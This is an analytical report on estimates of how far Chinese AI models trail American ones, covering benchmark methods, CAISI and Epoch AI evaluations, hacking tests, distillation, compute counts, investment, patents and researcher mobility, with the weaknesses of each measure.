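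A vote records only which answer someone liked better. If both models answer an everyday question correctly, the choice may come down to tone or layout, and the vote won't reflect whether one model could solve much harder problems. Developers can also adapt to Arena. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that companies that can privately test several versions of a model have an advantage, and that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena.

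### CAISI's eight months

CAISI used tasks with checkable answers instead of votes. Its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, relies on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together on one scale. Examiners normally use it on students. Here the models are the students, and the chance that a model solves a task is

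p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A program takes the models' results, in this case from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. The method can therefore compare models that took partly different tests.

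CAISI rates models on an Elo-type scale, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's (10^(460/400)). Each score has a margin of error of ±28 points. If those errors are independent, the true multiple probably lies between 11 and 18.

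The effect of this gap depends on how difficult the task is. If DeepSeek V4 has a 10% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should have about a 61% chance, and if DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. On an easy task that DeepSeek V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time, a difference that a short test could easily miss. The benchmark results in the evaluation roughly follow this pattern.

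| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
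| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

For most of these rows, the odds ratio is below 14. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 4.4 times the other model's. One reason is that the figure of 14 applies to a single task of fixed difficulty, while a benchmark also includes tasks that both models solve or neither can.

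To convert points into months, CAISI looked for the time when American models were at DeepSeek V4's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points since then, or nearly 60 a month, so the 28-point margin on DeepSeek V4's score equals about two weeks. A gap in months depends on the leader's pace as well as the difference in ability. If American developers had taken 16 months to gain those 460 points, the same difference in ability would have been a 16-month lag.

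The lag looks much smaller in DeepSeek's own figures. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI got worse results for V4 on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including the two whose questions are not public. CAISI said it had committed to its overall suite beforehand, so it had not picked benchmarks for their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a badly configured copy of the model is unlikely to explain the difference.

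### Objections to CAISI's estimate

The eight-month estimate depends heavily on three of the nine benchmarks in the table: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. On the other six, DeepSeek V4 is never more than seven points behind. The fit also includes older benchmarks, but if it used only these nine, those three would carry half the total weight, because CAISI weights five subject areas equally and has only one current benchmark each for abstract reasoning and hacking. Someone who cares mainly about science questions could fairly object that eight months overstates the gap. The reply is that the other six tests are mostly too easy to separate strong models. Committing to a suite in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing tests after seeing the scores, but it doesn't show that the suite gives each skill the right weight.

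The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model. If GPT-5.5's odds of success were 14 times DeepSeek V4's on every task, the two models should not have tied on PUMaC, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear. DeepSeek V4's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI filled it in from a subset of the tasks.

Test conditions are also disputed. In the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of benchmark data, a reader pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores were lower than the official ones, at 63% against about 69% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% against 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI averages across tasks, unlike the official method. This lowers both American scores by about six points, so it probably has little effect on the comparison with DeepSeek, but it means that CAISI scores are not directly comparable with official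 ones. CAISI also belongs to a department with an interest in the result, as described earlier, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench without the questions.

CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The fall from eight months to six may be partly real progress, but the two figures do not form a clear trend because the July results cover four subject areas and leave out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4's weakest areas.

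### Epoch AI's long-run average

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has followed the gap for longer. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory, but with scores on whole benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch estimates the ability a model needs to score 50% and how sharply scores rise with ability around that point. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

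For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long ago the leading American model had been no better than the best Chinese model available that day. It treated scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023.

The lag measured this way depends heavily on the date of measurement. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops suddenly. The model data behind the seven-month average end in December 2025. At that point no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months and still growing. A journalist who calculated the gap just after a big Chinese release would get a much lower figure than one who did so the week before, even if both used the method correctly.

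### Open models and Chinese models

Some widely used estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, between January and late May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This estimate doesn't directly measure the gap between the countries, but readers may take it that way because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

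The groups of Chinese and open-weight models overlap but are not the same. On Arena in March 2026, the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was 39 points behind the leader and was not open-weight. The top open-weight model, GLM-5, was also Chinese and was 49 points behind. In earlier years the best open-weight model was sometimes American, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models and found nearly the same results from Llama 3.1 onwards, but a notably larger gap before it.

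The rules for a tie also differ. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When the open-weight model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The difference between the four-month figure and the seven-month average for China comes partly from the groups compared and partly from the tie rule, so it does not show that the gap nearly halved.

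### Public and private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* offers the broadest evidence that the measured gap depends on whether the tests are public or private. Its authors, who run the private benchmark WeirdML, collected results from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. They set score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model an open-weight model reached each threshold. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed several thresholds on 20 January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed on 12 September 2024, a gap of 4.3 months.

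Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The authors suspect that developers of open-weight models fail to remove all the public questions from their training data, tune their models to the public tests, or both. Epoch AI also observes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and considers tuning a plausible reason. DeepSeek's two-month figure and CAISI's eight-month figure fit this pattern.

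On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew, even though Arena's voters had almost stopped noticing it.

Private tests have biases too, several of which would exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores slightly. CAISI avoided this by using servers it controlled. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. To test closed American models, testers have to send ARC-AGI questions to the companies' own systems, so those questions could leak. Either problem would favor American models.

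The authors also used Claude Opus 4.7 to decide which results were complete enough to count, then overruled some of its decisions. They think the gap is probably larger on real work than on private tests, though they call this speculation. Their reasoning is that big American companies have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores.

### Kimi K3, looking backward and forward

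On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that revived the claim that China had caught up. In the company's own 35 tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the tests covered vision or carrying out tasks as an agent, and none covered hacking, biology or serious mathematics.

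The analysis distinguishes two ways of measuring a lag. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower is expected to take to reach the leader's current level.

The backward-looking gap depended on the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked Kimi K3 above Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and below Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. scaling01 interpolated between them and got a gap of about 1.5 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index, so the analysis treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. On a preliminary ECI score, which accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, Kimi K3 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, a gap of about five months. On FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven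 months old.

The five-month figure is itself uncertain. The preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That interval runs roughly from GPT-5.2's score to GPT-5.5's, as Epoch AI had published them in May, so the lag could have been about three to seven months.

scaling01 also projected when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI had no score for it, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures into a score of 161. The trend for Chinese models as a whole would reach that level in early March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Moonshot's and Z.ai's separate trends would reach it in late December 2026, almost nine months after the launch. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement, the remaining wait was about five to eight months.

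A backward-looking gap does not measure how far ahead the leader is now. Including Mythos Preview in the calculation left Kimi K3's gap unchanged, because Kimi K3 was much less capable than Mythos Preview. If an American company released a far stronger model tomorrow, the backward-looking gap would not change, even though Chinese developers would be much further behind.

The forward-looking gap is more useful to know, but estimating it requires a forecast. The 11-month estimate has a 90% interval of about nine to 14 months, even with the target score treated as certain. The choice of index matters even more. In the same analysis, Chinese models overtake American ones in 2027 if the trend on Artificial Analysis's index continues, but never catch up if the trend on the ECI does.

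Kimi K3 had nevertheless "caught up" with American models in some skills. It came first in a public web design contest and matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

### The British and American hacking tests

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which Moonshot had left out. The model attacked a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

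In the second test, the models had to turn each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, with credit for partial success. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

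These results show a large deficit in one dangerous skill, but they don't translate precisely into a lag in months. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from the Chrome test alone and warned that the margin of error was wider than for other models. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so they were comparing Kimi K3 with systems that ordinary customers cannot use. In an earlier analysis described by The Decoder, UK AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

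A model that completes an attack only one time in ten may still be dangerous to a poorly defended company. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. A model's success rate is more useful for assessing that risk than how far it trails the American models.

### Distillation and unreleased models

Chinese developers achieve part of their models' measured performance by training them on the answers of more capable American models, a practice called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected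 distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the resulting models improved.

The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than at hacking. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect few on that subject. This explanation is plausible, but it fits GLM-5.2 badly. Anthropic accused that model's developer of distillation too, yet GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. CAISI found that it matched a model six months older in overall ability, but was similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Kimi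 K3's developer, Moonshot, may have just put less effort into hacking.

Better evidence that distillation matters comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which quotes an anonymous source as saying that American companies' safeguards against it had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If blocking access slows a model's development, access presumably helped, and past gaps may be a poor guide to future ones. Unlike any of the indexes, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own computing power, researchers and data from what they derive from the United States.

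All the indexes also cover only the models that companies let others test. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Measuring from that date instead of the launch would lengthen the forward-looking gap from 11 months to more than 12 months.

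scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up mainly because American companies were holding back stronger models for legal and safety reasons, and that more thorough American testing might add another month to the gap. Chinese companies have unreleased models too. A fair correction would need completion dates from both countries, and companies seldom publish them.

### Estimates from October and November 2026

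The most favourable recent figures for China come from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The October figure of about 3% in China Daily, mentioned earlier, followed the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September.

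Neither article explains the calculation, but ChinaTechNews mentions LiveBench, a public ranking based on test scores. If the percentages come from such scores, they have a real zero and mean more than Stanford's 2.7%. They could still mislead near the top of the scale. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly trails one that answers 62% by about 3%, and the two are nearly alike. A model that answers 97% correctly trails a perfect one by about the same proportion, although it makes errors and the perfect one makes none.

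Other recent estimates are individual judgements. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that in July DeepSeek's founder put China six to 18 months behind, mainly because it lacks computing power.

On 27 November, the technology site Tom's Hardware put a figure of nine months in the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The figure matches an internal estimate that DeepSeek researchers made in October. The News International, which reported the estimate a day earlier, wrote that the researchers thought they were about three to six months behind and that this could grow to nine if they completely lost the ability to distil American models. The nine months are therefore a forecast for a situation that had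 not yet occurred. DeepSeek's researchers know their own unreleased work better than any outside tester, but outsiders cannot check how they arrived at the number.

Slower releases could also lengthen the measured gap. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. The backward-looking gap grows every day until the next release, so doubling the interval would add about three months to one company's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Releases by other Chinese companies would reduce the effect on the national figure.

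Neither CAISI nor Epoch AI appears to have published an estimate of the US-China gap that covers the releases of October and November 2026. Z.ai, for instance, released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, and the claim that it matches models several times its size comes from the company itself. The table lists the main estimates and the conclusions they can support.

| Measure | Date | Figure | What it can support |
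|---|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings, Stanford HAI | March 2026 | 39 points, published as 2.7% | Voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks, cited by CAISI | April 2026 | About 2 months | DeepSeek V4 is close to the frontier on tests its developer chose |
| Item response theory, CAISI | May 2026 | 460 points, about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 roughly matches GPT-5 across CAISI's tests |
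| Item response theory, CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | GLM-5.2's level, on a somewhat different set of tests |
| ECI, US and China, Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Average 7 months, range 4 to 14 | The usual lag between released models |
| ECI, open and closed, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | The lag of open-weight models from any country |
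| Score marks, *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) | Public tests probably flatter open-weight models |
| Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 | July 2026 | About 1.5 months | Kimi K3 is near the frontier in everyday coding and agent work |
| Preliminary ECI, scaling01 | July 2026 | About 5 months | Kimi K3's general level, give or take two months |
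| Forward-looking trend, scaling01 | July 2026 | About 9 to 11 months | A forecast of when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview |
| Simulated network attack, UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Step 17 against 28.5, out of 32 | A large American lead in hacking, with no figure in months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% | A narrowing gap on its own measure |
| DeepSeek researchers, in The News International | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months, or 9 without distillation | What insiders expect under stated conditions |

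## What compute, investment and talent figures show

Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models less than a year behind the best American ones. The resources that go into the models look far less even. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and its AI companies attracted 23 times as much private investment in 2025. China, however, leads by a wide margin in patents and papers.

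### Compute owned, located and rented

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production data. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* had put China's share at just over 5%. The two estimates count chips differently, so the higher figure does not mean that China's share doubled. The April figure covers chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled ones, while the October figure sorts chips by the country they reached.

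A chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another and be used by a company from a third. If the American company Oracle rents chips in a Malaysian data centre to ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, the chips are American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. Ownership is also a poor guide to how many chips American developers use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

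In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count all the computing power Chinese companies can use. He measured it in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The table's last column adds up the rows and compares the total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide.

| Origin of the chips | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Running total, share of world |
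|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2% |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 7% |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 9% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 14% |

The running total shows why most of the published shares disagree. The first two rows roughly match Epoch AI's definition of ownership. They add up to 7%, compared with Epoch AI's 5%, partly because Zakaria included about ten smaller Chinese chip designers, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks only Huawei. Adding smuggled chips gives 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI found by location. A journalist can therefore correctly write that China has a twentieth, a tenth or a seventh of the world's AI compute, provided they explain what they are counting.

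Smuggling is one of the least certain parts of the count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It started with indictments and press investigations that together allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then assumed that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and combined the result with a second estimate based on the number of black-market sellers and their typical sales.

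Epoch AI largely guessed the detection rate, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which accounts for much of the uncertainty in the estimate. Trade records offer some independent support for the estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Replacing Zakaria's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's would raise China's share of usable compute only from 14% to 15%.

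Rented compute matters more, and Zakaria calls his estimate of it "the mother of all uncertainties". He also doubts that Chinese companies can use it for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected in the comments that distance is no obstacle to training. The objection seems right, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. Moonshot also expects that its major releases would slow down without computing power abroad, which suggests that Chinese developers use rented chips for more than serving customers.

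In ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino cross-checked Zakaria's total by working backwards from the workload of Chinese AI systems. He estimated that serving users keeps 237,000 H100 equivalents running at any moment. He divided this by 55% to allow for idle time, which gives about 431,000, and added 128,000 for training. He then divided the sum by 20%, his guess at the share of all Chinese AI chips in operation at a given moment. The result was 2.8 million, almost exactly the same as Zakaria's total.

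The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino's answer depends heavily on his guess that 20% of chips are working at a given moment. A guess of 30% would have given 1.9 million chips, and 10% would have given 5.6 million. His method also appears to allow for idle chips twice. He divided a number that already includes idle chips by 20%, but if 20% of all chips are working, he should have divided only the number at work. By his own figures that number is about 271,000, counting training as a yearly average, so the total would be about 1.4 million.

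Little official information is available, and China's computing infrastructure is so opaque that Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025 and China 15%. These older figures still circulate, but the same lack of transparency affects them.

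Satellite images can help estimate the computing capacity of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images of a data centre in Inner Mongolia to check for finished buildings, turning fans and vapour above the cooling towers. It combines these signs with company statements and estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

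### From chips to computing power

A count of chips says little about compute because one chip may do many times the work of another. The usual conversion is

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak speed / the H100's peak speed)

where speed means 8-bit operations per second. Huawei's production shows how much difference this makes. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia, so Huawei's output looks about a quarter as large.

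Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they will provide less than 4% as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the share rises to 6%. About 1.07 million of Huawei's chips are versions of its new Ascend 950, each roughly half as fast as an Nvidia H100, for a total of about 535,000 H100 equivalents. The other 430,000 are older Ascend 910Cs. ChinaTalk's figures imply that each of these equals 0.77 of an H100, which adds about 330,000. The sum of 865,000 is close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI calculated. Nvidia's chips average nearly four times the power of an H100, for a total of 23 million H100 equivalents.

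Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and a teardown of its 910C found processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to use only Chinese memory.

Converting chips to H100 equivalents also has weaknesses, some of which make China's computing power look smaller than it is. Between late 2023 and April 2025, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. These count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents. Yet Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests, because that work depends heavily on memory. Similarly, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at low-precision arithmetic,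 but it moves data to and from memory only twice as fast as the better version of the 950.

Other weaknesses in the figures make China look better. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers get less of the chips' theoretical speed. Less efficient hardware can also inflate a country's share of compute when it is measured by electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI ownership data to put China at around 11% of world AI compute in gigawatts, while the same data give 5% by performance.

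Official Chinese figures also need converting. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about two petaflops with 8-bit numbers and about one with 16-bit numbers, so that total could equal 0.8 million H100s or 1.6 million.

All these shares go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. A change in American policy could change the shares even faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips alone would provide more compute than Zakaria estimates China can now use in total.

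### What $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion leaves out

Stanford HAI reports that investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones. The figures come from the data company Quid, which counts financing such as venture capital for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

The ratio of 23 to 1 is unusually high. The growth rates that Stanford HAI gives for each country imply a ratio of about 12 to 1 in 2024. A few very large deals can change it substantially. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 was more than three times the Chinese total for the whole year. The ratio was lower for companies receiving their first funding, of which 1,953 were American and 161 were Chinese.

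Quid's figures omit Chinese government guidance funds, through which the state invests in industries it wants to develop. Researchers cited by Stanford HAI estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Comparing these multi-decade totals with one year of American investment would be misleading.

A longer period gives a fairer comparison. Since 2013, private investment has totaled $757.3 billion in the United States and $131.8 billion in China, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1. The ratio falls to about 2.5 to 1 after adding the guidance funds' $184 billion to the Chinese total and $20.4 billion in US government AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 to the American total. This rough calculation probably overstates China's relative investment, because the guidance-fund total starts in 2000 and Quid may already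 have counted some of the funds' deals. But the guidance-fund total also stops in 2023, before China announced a further $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

The investment figures also leave out what established companies spend from their own income, which probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI compute, so much of that spending is presumably theirs. Large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also pay for AI out of their own income. Adding capital spending to private investment would count some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic use part of what they raise to rent chips from the companies doing the capital spending.

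A dollar buys more engineering work in China, where salaries are lower, but it buys less compute. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 performs about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar as Huawei's best chip, assuming that Huawei charges $20,000. Smuggled Nvidia chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A developer whose largest expense is compute may therefore get less for $12.4 billion in China than in America.

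### Patents and papers

China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States 12.1%, according to Stanford HAI. A patented invention may be trivial or unrelated to frontier models. One of Stanford HAI's examples is a Chinese patent on allocating computing resources among services. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, adds that Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of their patents internationally, so most undergo review only in China.

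American patents receive 52% of all citations to AI patents, and Chinese ones 30%. Citations are better evidence of influence than a count of patents, but this measure favours the United States. Inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country. The data also go back to patents granted in 2010, when America had a much larger share, and those older patents have had longer to collect citations. Citations between the two countries favour China, since American filings often cite Chinese patents and Chinese filings seldom cite American ones.

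Publication counts have similar problems. China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, but Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39% of all AI publications that year. Counts of the hundred most-cited papers each year are more informative. American institutions contributed to 64 of these papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while the number with contributions from Chinese institutions rose from 33 to 41.

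That trend is evidence that Chinese research has become stronger. It is weaker evidence of who can build the best model, because companies build the models and increasingly keep their methods secret. Industry accounted for six of the hundred most-cited papers in 2024 but more than 90% of the notable models released in 2025. Of those models, 50 were American and 30 Chinese.

### Where researchers train, work and move

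The number of researchers working in a country and the number moving there can change in opposite directions. A country may have the most researchers in the world and still attract fewer newcomers each year.

The best-known historical figures on talent come from MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which traced the careers of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share who earned their first degree in China rose from 29% in the 2019 sample to 47% in the 2022 sample. The share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. On these figures, China was training the most researchers and the United States still employed the most, though its lead was shrinking.

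This shift did not require researchers to leave America. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still working in the United States. China's gains therefore probably come more from graduates who stayed in China than from people who returned. DeepSeek fits this pattern, since more than half of the roughly 200 people who wrote its papers had never studied or worked outside China, according to researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

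Samples of authors at one conference poorly represent engineers at companies that publish little, and may leave out people who build data centres or write software for chips. The Carnegie study also began with people already established in America, so it provides little evidence about whether a student finishing a doctorate today would stay.

More recent figures suggest that America is attracting fewer people. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The full index measures mobility as net flow (arrivals minus departures). If the 89% refers to net flow, part of the fall could come from more people leaving, and the drop in arrivals could be much smaller. America still gained more researchers than it lost in 2025.

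The same figures cannot show whether China is winning researchers from America, so the 89% fall would not support a headline declaring a Chinese victory. The figures come from Zeki, a data company that identifies AI talent outside China. Zeki counted about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in second-placed India, but its ranking does not include China.

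### Why large input gaps and small score gaps can both be right

Part of the conflict disappears when both gaps are in the same unit. The compute gap is usually a ratio and the model gap a number of months, and rapid growth turns even a large ratio into a fairly short delay:

delay in months = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, a ratio of 7.2. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the American stock grew at the same rate, the United States had as much compute about 20 months ago as China has now. This gap is backward-looking, like CAISI's eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the same ratio would equal a gap of about 26 months.

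That still leaves the compute gap roughly three to four times as long as Epoch AI's seven-month average for models. Time lags account for some of the difference, because chips take weeks or months to start running after delivery, and developers then need time to train, test and release a model. The models that testers compared in 2026 therefore depended largely on chips delivered earlier, when the two countries were more evenly matched. Epoch AI found that the Chinese-owned share of world compute had fallen over the years.

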